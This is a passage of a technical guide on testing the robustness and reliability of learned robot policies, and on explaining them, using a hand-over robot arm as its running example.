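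Making a policy's skills more general does not correct a wrong aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a policy with a better model of its surroundings may pursue that aim more competently.

### What recent perturbation tests found

Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and six standard ones in simulation. Both groups got worse as the disturbances grew stronger, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is a fixed reference for good performance. When several disturbances acted together, even the best robust methods scored less than half of what they did without disturbances. Passing a separate test for each disturbance is therefore poor evidence that a robot can handle them in combination.

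Most other recent tests concern policies that learned from demonstrations and take camera images as input. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six large models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Their average success rate was 58.26 per cent when the camera's viewpoint changed and 60.35 per cent when the robot changed. The model that did best under normal conditions dropped to 73.91 per cent across all disturbances, and to 40.22 per cent when the camera moved. The most robust model, at 85.31 per cent, had ranked below several others under normal conditions.

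*OA-WAM* (2026) confirmed the problem on a real arm in 480 trials with disturbances. The researchers moved an external camera and turned it by 10 or 15 degrees, as if someone had knocked it, while the software still used the old position. Two existing policies lost 35 to 50 percentage points, and the researchers' own policy lost 20 on one task and 30 on another. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions in which conditions change dynamically, and several policies lost 13 to 28 points.

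Changes in lighting often do less damage. In *RoboLab* (2026), simulated policies succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts under different shadows, colours and brightness, but usually needed the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its original position. The size of a change in the image also does not reliably predict its effect. In one of Chen's experiments, strong blur cut a policy's performance to a third of its normal level, while a brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much barely reduced it.

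A lighting test can also fail to test the policy if the cameras compensate for the change. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports 80 trials of four policies in a room dimmed to about one-eleventh of its original light. The recorded images were barely darker, so the trials tested the cameras more than the policies. Testers should record what the policy receives as well as what they changed in the room.

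The part-taking arm's policy receives coordinates instead of images, but this only moves the weakness into the software that locates the hand. If a camera 80 centimetres from the hand tilts by 2 degrees, the software misplaces the hand by about 28 millimetres, nearly all of the permitted 30.

### A test plan for the part-taking arm

The plan below covers an industrial version of the arm. The values are illustrative, and a manufacturer would replace them with measurements from its own cameras, parts and workers.

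| Factor | Three settings within the operating conditions | Setting beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the hand's measured position | 0, 15 and 30 mm | 45 mm |
| Age of the position data | 0, 50 and 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Part | Lightest, typical and heaviest on the list | Heavier than any on the list |
| Joint wear | New, halfway to service, due for service | Overdue |
| Surface of the hand | Bare, thin dry glove, thin oily glove | Thick glove |
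| Movement of the hand | Still, trembling, slowly lowering | Suddenly pulled away |
| Place of the part | Middle of the palm, fingers, heel of the hand | Hanging over the edge |

The tester should vary the direction of the position error as well as its size, because an error towards the palm is more dangerous than one away from it. The test in the last row checks for goal misgeneralisation.

Testing starts with one factor at a time. *RoboSnap* (2026) applies each of its real-world disturbances separately so that researchers can trace a drop in performance to its cause. The next step is to test combinations, and seven factors with three settings each give 3⁷ = 2,187 of them. A simulator can run them all, but ten handovers for each on the real arm would take about 219 hours at 100 handovers an hour. A standard experimental design for the real arm needs only 18 combinations to include every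 pair of settings from any two factors at least once. The manufacturer should add the combinations that did worst in simulation, since three or four moderate disturbances together may do more harm than any pair.

Early trials, and any with settings beyond the operating conditions, should use an instrumented dummy hand. Volunteers can follow once the force limits have passed their own tests, and they should include people with small, large, stiff and trembling hands. The arm passes if it meets all of these criteria:

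- The force on the hand never exceeds 50 newtons, including in trials beyond the operating conditions.
- Within the operating conditions, the arm completes at least 99 per cent of handovers without triggering the force monitor. This applies to each tested combination, so that easy cases cannot hide a bad one.
- The gripper goes to the part wherever it lies on the hand.
- Beyond the operating conditions, the arm may give up, but it must stop or withdraw without trapping the hand.

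How many handovers each combination needs is a statistical question, but the results also depend on what counts as a failed handover. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) counts a handover as failed if the robot pinches the hand or is about to, drops the object, or gets stuck in a position from which it cannot recover. A handover therefore still fails if the volunteer pulls away just in time to avoid a pinch. It should also count as failed if the volunteer moves a hand to help, as some participants did in the *ContactRL* trials, because a busy worker may not do so.

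Testing on a grid of fixed settings can miss failures that occur between the grid points, for example at an error of 22 millimetres and a delay of 70 milliseconds. Eklund's institute works on counterexample-guided optimisation, in which a program searches for situations where a controller fails. For the arm, the program could calculate how far the force in each simulated handover stayed below 50 newtons, then try new settings near those with the smallest margin. It should run once with the safety layer and once without, because the layer can hide how often it has to correct the policy.

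The team then repeats the worst cases on the real arm with the dummy hand. If a failure also occurs there, the developers can add similar cases to the training, while the testers set others aside for the retest. If it occurs only in simulation, the simulator may need correcting. A search that finds no failure is encouraging, but the program may have started in the wrong place. It also cannot find a fault that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as a sleeve that hides the part from the camera.

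## Work out how much testing is enough

A test without failures shows that a robot probably fails less often than a certain rate, not that it never fails. The manufacturer can calculate that rate from the number of trials if the trials are independent, meaning that one trial's result does not affect the chances of another's.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the arm fails with probability p in each handover. The probability that n independent handovers all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a run has only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

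(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

In the trials by Mulkana and colleagues, none of the 360 real handovers exceeded 50 newtons, so the upper limit on the rate of exceeding that force is about 0.83 per cent per handover. At one handover a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, there could still be about four blows above 50 newtons per shift. The true rate may be far lower, since every force stayed below 10 newtons, but the count alone cannot rule out rare hard blows from a policy that is usually gentle.

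Some publications use a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5 per cent of the error probability on each side and changes the rule to about 3.7/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, uses this interval to show that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of at least 83.2 per cent. The one-sided limit would be 86.1 per cent.

The next table shows how many trials a one-sided claim needs.

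| Highest failure rate claimed | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The test plan for the part-taking arm requires 99 per cent of handovers to succeed in each of 18 combinations of conditions. With no failures allowed, that takes 18 × 299 = 5,382 handovers, or about 54 hours at 100 an hour. This is feasible, but a good policy may not pass. A policy that fails once in 200 handovers fails half as often as the plan allows, yet has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 without a failure. The team may prefer to run more trials and allow a few failures, but it has to choose both numbers before it starts.

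### Many handovers, few people

The 360 handovers came from only twelve people, who each did 30, and some of them consistently experienced higher forces than others. If someone's grip or posture makes a hard contact likely, it may do so in all 30 handovers, so 30 safe handovers with one person are only weak evidence that handovers with another person will be safe.

In the extreme case, the arm is either always safe or always unsafe for a given person. The experiment then has twelve independent results instead of 360, and the upper limit on the share of people at risk is

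1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22 per cent

Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of trials per person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. This is only a rough guide for rare failures, but it shows how quickly correlation reduces the evidence.

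| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0.83% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

The 22 per cent limit holds only if 30 handovers are enough to reveal that a person is at risk. If the arm strikes such a person too hard only once in 100 handovers, there is a 74 per cent chance that 30 handovers will not reveal the problem. The experiment then cannot rule out that as many as 85 per cent of people are at risk.

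The manufacturer needs to test more people, because more handovers with the same twelve would not solve this. To show that at most 5 per cent of people are at risk, it needs 59 participants without a failure, and for 1 per cent it needs 299. The participants also have to resemble the workforce, because testing more healthy volunteers would provide no evidence about a worker with a tremor.

Shared equipment, operators and continuous operation can also make trials correlated, according to *Physical AI*. If a technician calibrates the camera well on Monday morning, every trial that day benefits. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem for the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independence can make a reliability estimate extremely optimistic, because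 software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this can happen if the program that generates the test cases never produces the inputs that cause failures. For the arm, that could be a test rig that always presents the dummy hand at the same angle.

### Three million hours

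For a safety function, the relevant figure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. If they occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

T ≈ 3/λ

Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so supporting a claim to that level by testing alone takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One arm would have to run day and night for 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 arms working 2,000 hours a year would need a year and a half, with people beside them the whole time. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

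A simulator could run the equivalent number of handovers, about 300 million, much faster, but any error in its model of contact would affect all of them.

Testing alone is therefore impractical for a safety function at this level. The manufacturer has to use a component whose failure rate engineers can calculate, or a proof that covers every case within stated assumptions. The manufacturer then tests the assumptions, which may also fail. The shield of Thumm and Althoff assumes that no part of a person moves faster than 2 metres per second. If workers exceed that speed near the arm once in 1,000 hours, at most one in 1,000 of those movements can lead to a dangerous failure if the proof is to support a rate of one per million hours. Assumptions are usually easier to test than accident rates, because every reach gives a measurement of hand speed, whereas an accident may not occur for years.

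Proof and testing can also support each other. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few prior beliefs about the software, such as the probability that it has no faults, and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. If the prior evidence is too weak, even a long run without failures may not be convincing, so the 2022 paper on correlated tests advises assessors to strengthen that evidence before testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that with some prior beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure can restore the required confidence.

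By contrast, a few hundred or a few thousand real handovers can test the 99 per cent claim about the policy. Several methods reduce that number, but each works only under certain conditions.

### Correct the simulator with real trials

Simulated trials are cheap but biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the bias by running some trials in both the simulator and the real world. Their basic estimate is

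average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average comes from many simulated trials and the second from the few pairs of real and simulated trials. If the success rate in simulation is 95 per cent, and real trials average 4 percentage points lower than the simulated trials they are paired with, the estimate is 91 per cent. The method also calculates a confidence interval that allows for the small number of pairs.

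The researchers tested two policies that learned from demonstrations, but the method also works for RL because it uses only the scores. In one experiment, a Franka arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and place them on a plate. The team drew 60 objects at a time from a set of about 120, tried each in five positions, and added as many as 700 simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The 90 per cent confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, and the method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials. With the other policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed about 20 per cent fewer. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials.

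The method works only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. A manufacturer can check this with a small batch of pairs before paying for thousands of simulations. Beyond a certain point, more simulations do not help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. Because the method estimates an average, it is unsuitable for rare injuries. If a hard blow happens once in 10,000 handovers, 60 pairs will almost certainly not include one, so they cannot be used to correct the simulated estimate.

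### Look for rare failures on purpose

Testers can make dangerous conditions more common than they are in use, then correct for this in the calculation. The method is called importance sampling. Each trial receives a weight w, the probability of its conditions in normal use divided by their probability in the test, and the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × the sum of the weights of the failed trials

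Suppose the camera misplaces the hand by more than 25 millimetres in 1 per cent of real handovers, and the testers create such errors in half of 1,000 trials. Each trial with such an error has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If ten of these trials fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 5,000. Ordinary testing would need about 50,000 handovers to produce ten failures. But the testers have to know how common large errors are. If they actually occur in 3 per cent of handovers, the estimate is a third of what it should be.

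In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied this to RL. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and after about 300,000 training episodes it fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. The researchers trained a second network to predict falls from data on earlier, weaker versions of the policy, and used its predictions to choose starting postures. This method typically found a fall within 33 episodes. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

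This works only if the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one and the test covers every kind of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can miss the less likely kinds and so bias the estimated failure rate. For example, a search that concentrates on camera errors may never find that the gripper catches on loose gloves. Even a test that covers every kind of failure can be unreliable if a few trials have very large weights. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), Lorek, Nowak and colleagues restrict the choice of test conditions to keep the variance of the estimate finite, but they caution that this does not guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of trials. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial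 Sets* (2026) mixes ordinary and failure-prone conditions so that no weight exceeds a known maximum, which lets testers calculate a high-confidence limit on the failure rate.

Weighting trials unevenly also reduces how much information they provide. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on picking up a banana. They estimated failure rates of 3.72 per cent for the new method and 8.53 per cent for a comparison method, but the 50 weighted trials provided only about as much information as 12 ordinary ones. The researchers call the estimates imprecise and state that their results do not certify safety around people.

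Another way to save trials is to use a statistical model to choose which conditions to test next. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for camera viewpoint, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 real trials. Trials chosen this way are not a random sample, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them.

### Stop early without passing bad policies

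A team that watches results as they arrive may be tempted to stop when they look good, or to start again when they look bad. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of handovers has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 in a row without a failure. If the team gives it three attempts at this test, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 14 per cent.

Sequential tests let evaluators check the results repeatedly as data arrive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test that compares two policies by their successes and failures. Evaluators set the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand, and STEP calculates after each pair of trials whether there is enough evidence. In the paper's simulations, repeating an ordinary test as data arrived produced false positives more often than the permitted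 5 per cent, while STEP stayed within that limit and needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than other sequential tests.

On a real robot folding a towel, one policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials and another in 92 per cent. STEP would have separated them after 19 to 23 trials each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. For two other policies, with success rates of 68 and 76 per cent, it reached no decision after 100 trials each, because a gap that small is hard to detect with so few trials. *Physical AI* calculates that even the larger gap between 60 and 70 per cent takes about 356 trials per policy to detect with 80 per cent probability.

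A follow-up by the same group, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, uses graded scores, such as the share of steps completed. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, it becomes

X × (1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀))

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each pair counts and is set before that pair's result is known. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy succeeds where the old one fails, X grows by half. Eight such pairs in a row bring it to 25.6. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, so the team can stop testing when X reaches 20 with an error rate of at most 5 per cent.

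The researchers reanalysed an earlier study of five real tasks with 50 trials per policy and task. N-SCORE would have needed 286 of the 500 trials, compared with 376 for STEP, and neither method could tell the policies apart on one of the tasks. In simulation, N-SCORE would have needed 598 of 2,000. Graded scores save trials because they distinguish a policy that nearly finishes from one that never moves. But they can hide harm if a policy raises its average score by gripping better while bruising more hands, so contact force needs its own test.

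Both methods require independent trials. The towel trials started from only five arrangements, repeated ten times each, so they provide little evidence about other arrangements.

### Train more than once

RL training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so runs with different seeds can produce policies with very different failure rates, even with the same reward and simulator. Five humanoids that Uesato and colleagues trained averaged between 60,000 and 180,000 episodes per fall, and five simulated drivers averaged between 200 and 2,700 episodes per crash.

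A manufacturer that sells one frozen policy has to test that policy, and good results from policies trained with other seeds can't replace that test. Testing several seeds matters when the claim is about the training method, for example if the manufacturer plans to retrain the arm for each factory. Mulkana and colleagues trained with five seeds in simulation. Even if all five policies had been safe, the upper limit on the share of unsafe training runs would be 45 per cent.

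To support the claim, the team must also report every run. *Physical AI* recommends summaries such as the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out the worst quarter, which matters most for safety, so the report should also include the worst run.

### A checklist for published success rates

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes good practice for robot trials. The team writes down what counts as success before the trials start, and someone else scores the results. The team also uses camera images to match the starting positions, runs the policies in a mixed order hidden from the operator, and reports counts instead of percentages. Large benchmarks often fall short of good practice. According to the survey, RoboArena ran thousands of trials at seven institutions without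 reporting confidence intervals, and The Colosseum used one training seed per method.

The table applies similar questions to the 360 handovers.

| Question | Why it matters | The part-taking arm |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the trials, and when? | Developers may avoid cases they know to be hard | The researchers chose five objects and two hand positions |
| How many different people took part? | Repeated trials with one person reveal little about others | Twelve healthy people, whom the researchers told to be cautious |
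| What counted as a failure? | A gentle robot may still drop the part | The paper reports forces but no success rate for real handovers |
| Which resets, retries or interventions did the team exclude? | A person's help can turn a failure into a success | Some participants moved their hands to help, but the paper does not count these cases |
| Did the team fix the policy and limits beforehand? | Choosing the best result afterwards exaggerates performance | The team chose the reward in simulation, but does not state when it fixed the energy cap |
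| How many training runs did it report? | One lucky run may not be repeatable | Five in simulation, but the paper does not explain which policy went onto the real arm |

Choosing a policy by its test results can make it look more reliable than it is. If a team tests 20 policies 50 times each, and every one fails 2 per cent of the time, about seven will show no failures at all. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their lowest failure rates may be optimistic because they picked them from the test results. The same applies to limits such as force thresholds. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that choosing a system's operating point after seeing the data can make it look more reliable than a test with a predetermined one would. A team can still use a policy or threshold found this way, but has to test it again on new trials.

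## Choose explanations for the people who need them

Test results show how often a robot fails, but they do not show a worker where the arm is about to go or an engineer why it pressed too hard on one particular hand. A chart of reward terms may help the engineer, but a worker with a hand under the gripper has no time to read it. The manufacturer should therefore work out what each person has to decide before choosing the explanation.

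### Start from the decision

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) matches explanations to four phases of a project: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Developers can use long and complex explanations, but people who work with the finished robot need fast, concise ones that do not distract them. The table applies this idea to five people, including an accident investigator, who is not listed in the survey's overview.

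| Person and decision | Content | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: hold still or move away? | Where the arm will go next, and whether it has located the hand | Before the arm moves | Light, sound or a marked area on the bench |
| Clinician: continue, adjust or override? | Current assistance, distance from its limits, and whether the patient is within the operating conditions | Throughout the session, with early warnings | A few labelled quantities and an alarm |
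| Engineer: what to change? | Which inputs and reward terms led to the action | After a failure | Charts, comparisons and replays |
| Assessor: does the behaviour match the specification? | Rules that cover the operating conditions, and exceptions to them | Before sale and after each update | Decision tree or summary with counts |
| Investigator: what happened? | Sensor data, proposed and executed actions, and interventions | Recorded during use, read afterwards | Event log with exact times |

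The AI Act does not require an explanation of every action, so the manufacturer has some freedom in choosing what to explain. The clinician's row needs particular care. A display can help a clinician decide whether the patient should take another step in the exoskeleton, but it cannot help anyone override a wrong torque within a single step.

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) bases explanations for people without technical training on the robot's probability of completing its task. A clinician could act on "this patient has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the next stair", provided about seven in ten such attempts succeed.

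### Show the worker where the arm will go

A projector can mark the area of the bench that the gripper is about to enter, and a light can show that the cameras have found the worker's hand. A written sentence is too slow, because an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 75 centimetres in the three seconds someone might take to read it.

The policy is often a poor source of such signals because it chooses only one short movement at a time. The software has to get the destination from the program that assigns the task, or run the policy forward in a simulator, assuming the hand stays still. It should also account for the safety layer, or the projector may mark a place that the shield blocks the arm from entering.

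Research on explanations offers little help with this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain an action by the states it should lead to, 10 that use expected rewards, and only 1 that uses possible future actions.

Too many signals are also a problem. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), people played a cooking game with a learned partner that announced its next subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot. Continuous announcements overwhelmed people in the pilot tests, so the researchers limited them to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the player blocked the partner's path, and kept them at least six seconds apart. Several players who received text did not notice it until later sessions, while nobody reported this about speech.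 The partner sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so its announcement no longer matched its actions. The 38 participants did not score significantly better with explanations.

More predictable movement may help people more than a better explanation. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023), 26 people chose how a robot should move around obstacles on a grid. They understood the robot's movements better when it followed their preference than when it ignored the preference and explained its actions. This suggests that the arm that takes parts should always approach from the same side.

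If the risk assessment relies on workers keeping their hands away while a light is red, the light performs a safety function and needs a performance level. A manufacturer can avoid this requirement by using the light only for convenience.

### Divide an action's value among the reward terms

Many RL algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. An engineer who sees only that one action has a value of 499 and another 487 cannot tell why the robot chose the first. Reward decomposition keeps a separate estimate for each term c of the reward:

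Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The developer divides the reward into terms that people understand. The network then learns one value per term, and the robot takes the action with the highest sum. During training, every estimate has to be based on the robot's next action also maximising the sum. Otherwise, the estimate for reaching the hand would be based on a fast approach, and the estimate for force on a gentle one.

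The following invented example compares a slow and a fast step of the part-taking arm near a palm.

| Reward term | Slow step | Fast step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the hand | 420 | 460 | −40 |
| Gentle contact | 72 | 42 | +30 |
| Smoothness | −3 | −7 | +4 |
| Suitable step size | 10 | −8 | +18 |
| Total | 499 | 487 | +12 |

The last column is called a reward difference explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the reasons that decided the choice. The slow step's disadvantages add up to 40 points. Gentle contact contributes only 30 points in its favour, but gentle contact and step size together contribute 48. The minimal explanation is therefore that the arm moved slowly because the gains in gentleness and step size outweighed the delay, and it omits smoothness because that made no difference to the outcome.

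If a developer has written the reward as one block of code, a large language model can split it into components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives the model the code and a description of the system, and asks for a function that returns each component separately, with its name. The developer should use recorded data to check that the components add up to the original reward and that each one measures what its name suggests.

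### A warehouse robot with five reward terms

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021), a master's thesis written at Ericsson, applied reward decomposition to a small mobile robot in a simulated warehouse with people and conveyor belts. A conventional navigation system chose the route, and the RL policy multiplied the speed by one of twelve factors, from 0 to 1.4. The policy's 17 inputs included the distance to the closest obstacle in each of twelve directions and the highest risk rating among the obstacles in view.

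The five reward terms covered distance from obstacles, suitable speed, progress towards the goal, collisions and turning direction. In one situation, the robot was close to a person and chose to stop, the action with the highest total reward. In another, it approached an obstacle at high speed and chose a factor of 0.9, although 0.4 would have produced a higher reward. Charts of the five terms showed the engineer where the difference came from.

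However, these charts probably do not explain the network's choice. A robot that follows its Q-values always picks the action with the highest total, and Iucci excluded random actions from the analysis, so a chosen action can score lower than an alternative only if the charts show the formula's immediate rewards instead of the network's learned values. An engineer can use them to see whether the action was good according to the formula, but not why the network chose it.

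The names of the terms can also mislead. In the code printed in the thesis, the condition for an obstacle straight ahead is true for any obstacle that is not on the left. The next condition, which should detect that the robot is not turning, is always true. The robot therefore loses points for "direction" whenever the nearest obstacle is ahead or on the right, whichever way it turns. If the experiments used this code, an engineer who saw a large direction penalty would wrongly conclude that the robot had turned towards the obstacle.

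Iucci also described the whole policy in plain language. The software sorts each recorded state into one of nine groups by the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, finds the most frequent action in each group, and merges groups with the same action into one sentence. In the resulting description, the robot stops if an obstacle is within 29.5 centimetres (the critical zone) and slows down if it is in the warning zone. If the nearest obstacle is further away, the robot keeps its speed when slow and speeds up otherwise.

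This description helps find errors. After only 1,000 training steps, the same method showed that a fast robot would speed up when an obstacle was in the critical zone, which is dangerous. The later description showed that a slow robot did not speed up when it had plenty of space, so Iucci proposed changing the reward.

An assessor could not rely on the description, because it gives only the most frequent action. When the robot was fast and an obstacle was in the critical zone, it stopped in 47 per cent of cases and sped up in 15 per cent. Iucci collected these data while the robot was still learning, so the finished policy may have done better. But the description would be "I will stop" whether the robot sped up in 1 per cent of cases or 40. A summary for an assessor should give the percentages and list every group in which the robot ever did something dangerous.

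### Ask what mattered and what would change the action

A saliency map shows which inputs most affected an action. The software takes one observation, changes each input slightly or covers each patch of a camera image in turn, and measures how much the action changes. It shows the results as a ranking or a heat map. If a map for the handover policy highlights the worker's sleeve instead of the hand, the engineer has a reason to test other sleeves. A map that highlights the hand is less informative, because the policy may respond to the hand and still move too fast. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) also object that methods like this treat each decision separately, whereas a robot's action affects what happens many steps later.

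A contrastive explanation, such as the comparison of the slow and fast steps, tells people why a robot took one action instead of another. Iucci's software generates these explanations from its policy description. When asked why the robot had not slowed down, it answered that the nearest obstacle was in the safe zone and that the robot slows down when one is in the warning zone. This method fails when the robot has departed from its most frequent action, which may be when someone asks for an explanation.

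A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the robot to act differently. The software takes the recorded state and the action the person expected, then searches for the smallest change in the state that produces this action. An engineer might learn that the arm would have slowed down if the camera had placed the hand 2 centimetres higher. That points to a camera error, which the engineer can test. The search must only consider changes that could happen, so it must exclude states such as a worker's palm being inside the bench. Retzlaff and colleagues add that for complex models, people may need many such explanations before they understand the overall behaviour.

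### Turn the network into a decision tree

An assessor needs rules that cover the whole policy. A decision tree provides them as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gripper is within 10 centimetres of the hand, with an action at the end of each branch. In policy distillation, a simpler model learns to copy the network. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses an algorithm called DAgger, which works as follows:

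1. Run the network and record each state together with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the state.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.

The third step is needed because a small mistake by the tree can lead to states that the network would never have reached, and the original recordings contain no examples of what to do in them.

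A person can read the resulting policy, at least in principle. A tree with 1,024 endpoints has at least one branch with ten or more questions. An assessor can follow one branch but may struggle to check all 1,024. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many questions to approximate the distance between two moving objects. A developer can make the tree much smaller by supplying that distance as an input. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also considers oblique trees, whose questions may combine several inputs.

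Trees can also make a robot's movements less steady, which matters when it touches people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) used a tree to copy a network that balances a pole. The network could apply any force, but the tree had only one fixed force for each endpoint, so it kept the pole swinging within a small range instead of holding it perfectly upright. The paper also measures chattering, the rate at which the force switches direction. A robot arm that chattered near a person's palm could tap it repeatedly.

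### Explain the safety layer

When a safety layer such as a shield replaces an action, explaining only the policy can mislead people, because the policy did not choose what the robot did. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that the shield is itself a kind of black box to its user, and suggests simplifying shields into decision trees, even if they then intervene a little more often.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for shields that store the permitted actions for every state in a large table. It calculates the risk of each action, assuming that the robot takes the safest available actions afterwards, and compares the risk with a threshold. The explanation then has three levels:

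1. A decision tree classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. In a critical situation, only some actions are below the risk threshold, and in a dangerous one, none are.
2. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits in that kind of situation and why.
3. A diagram shows how a blocked action could lead to harm.

In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, so they are 4 metres apart. The situation is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the shield permits only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

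In the largest test, a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the tree for the first level had 57 and those for the second had 45 on average. In simpler tests, the single tree was already small, so adding levels helped little. The researchers measured explainability by tree size and have not yet tested the explanations with users.

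The method needs a model with a finite number of states, so it cannot be applied directly to Thumm and Althoff's shield, which calculates with continuous positions. But each of that shield's stops already has a simple explanation, because the shield identifies which two capsules overlapped. The display could show that the gripper and the left hand might touch within 0.2 seconds.

*xSRL* shows risk alongside performance. Shefin and colleagues train two additional networks, one to estimate the future task reward after an action and the other to estimate the future cost of safety violations. This works on a finished policy without access to its internal structure. The software groups similar states, labels each group with both estimates, and draws a graph in which arrows represent actions. If a separate safety policy sometimes takes over, the graph also shows which policy made most of the decisions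 in each group.

The team used the graph to find weaknesses in a simulated navigation policy. They forced bad actions in the states with the highest estimated risk, saw how the policy failed, and added a safety policy that takes over when the risk exceeds a threshold. This made the navigation policy much safer without retraining. The graph is more useful for debugging than for predicting individual actions, since it predicted only 63 per cent of actions correctly without an attack and about a third with the safety policies in place.

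### Record what the safety layer did

After an accident, the investigator needs to know what the robot sensed, what the policy proposed, what the safety layer changed and what the motors did. The Machinery Regulation already requires certain safety software to allow data about its decisions to be recorded. A useful log entry for the part-taking arm would contain:

- the time, from one clock shared by the cameras, the policy and the safety layer
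- the policy's inputs and the action it proposed
- the action that the arm carried out
- which limit triggered the intervention, and by how much the proposed action would have exceeded it
- the measured force, speed and joint angles
- the versions of the policy, the safety layer and their settings.

A shield that checks every 4 milliseconds makes 900,000 checks an hour, so a list of every result would be too long to read. The software can store the raw numbers continuously and create a readable entry only when the shield starts or stops intervening. For a policy with nine inputs, storing 250 readings a second at four bytes per number takes only about 32 megabytes an hour. Camera images need far more space, so the system might keep only those from a few seconds before and after each intervention.

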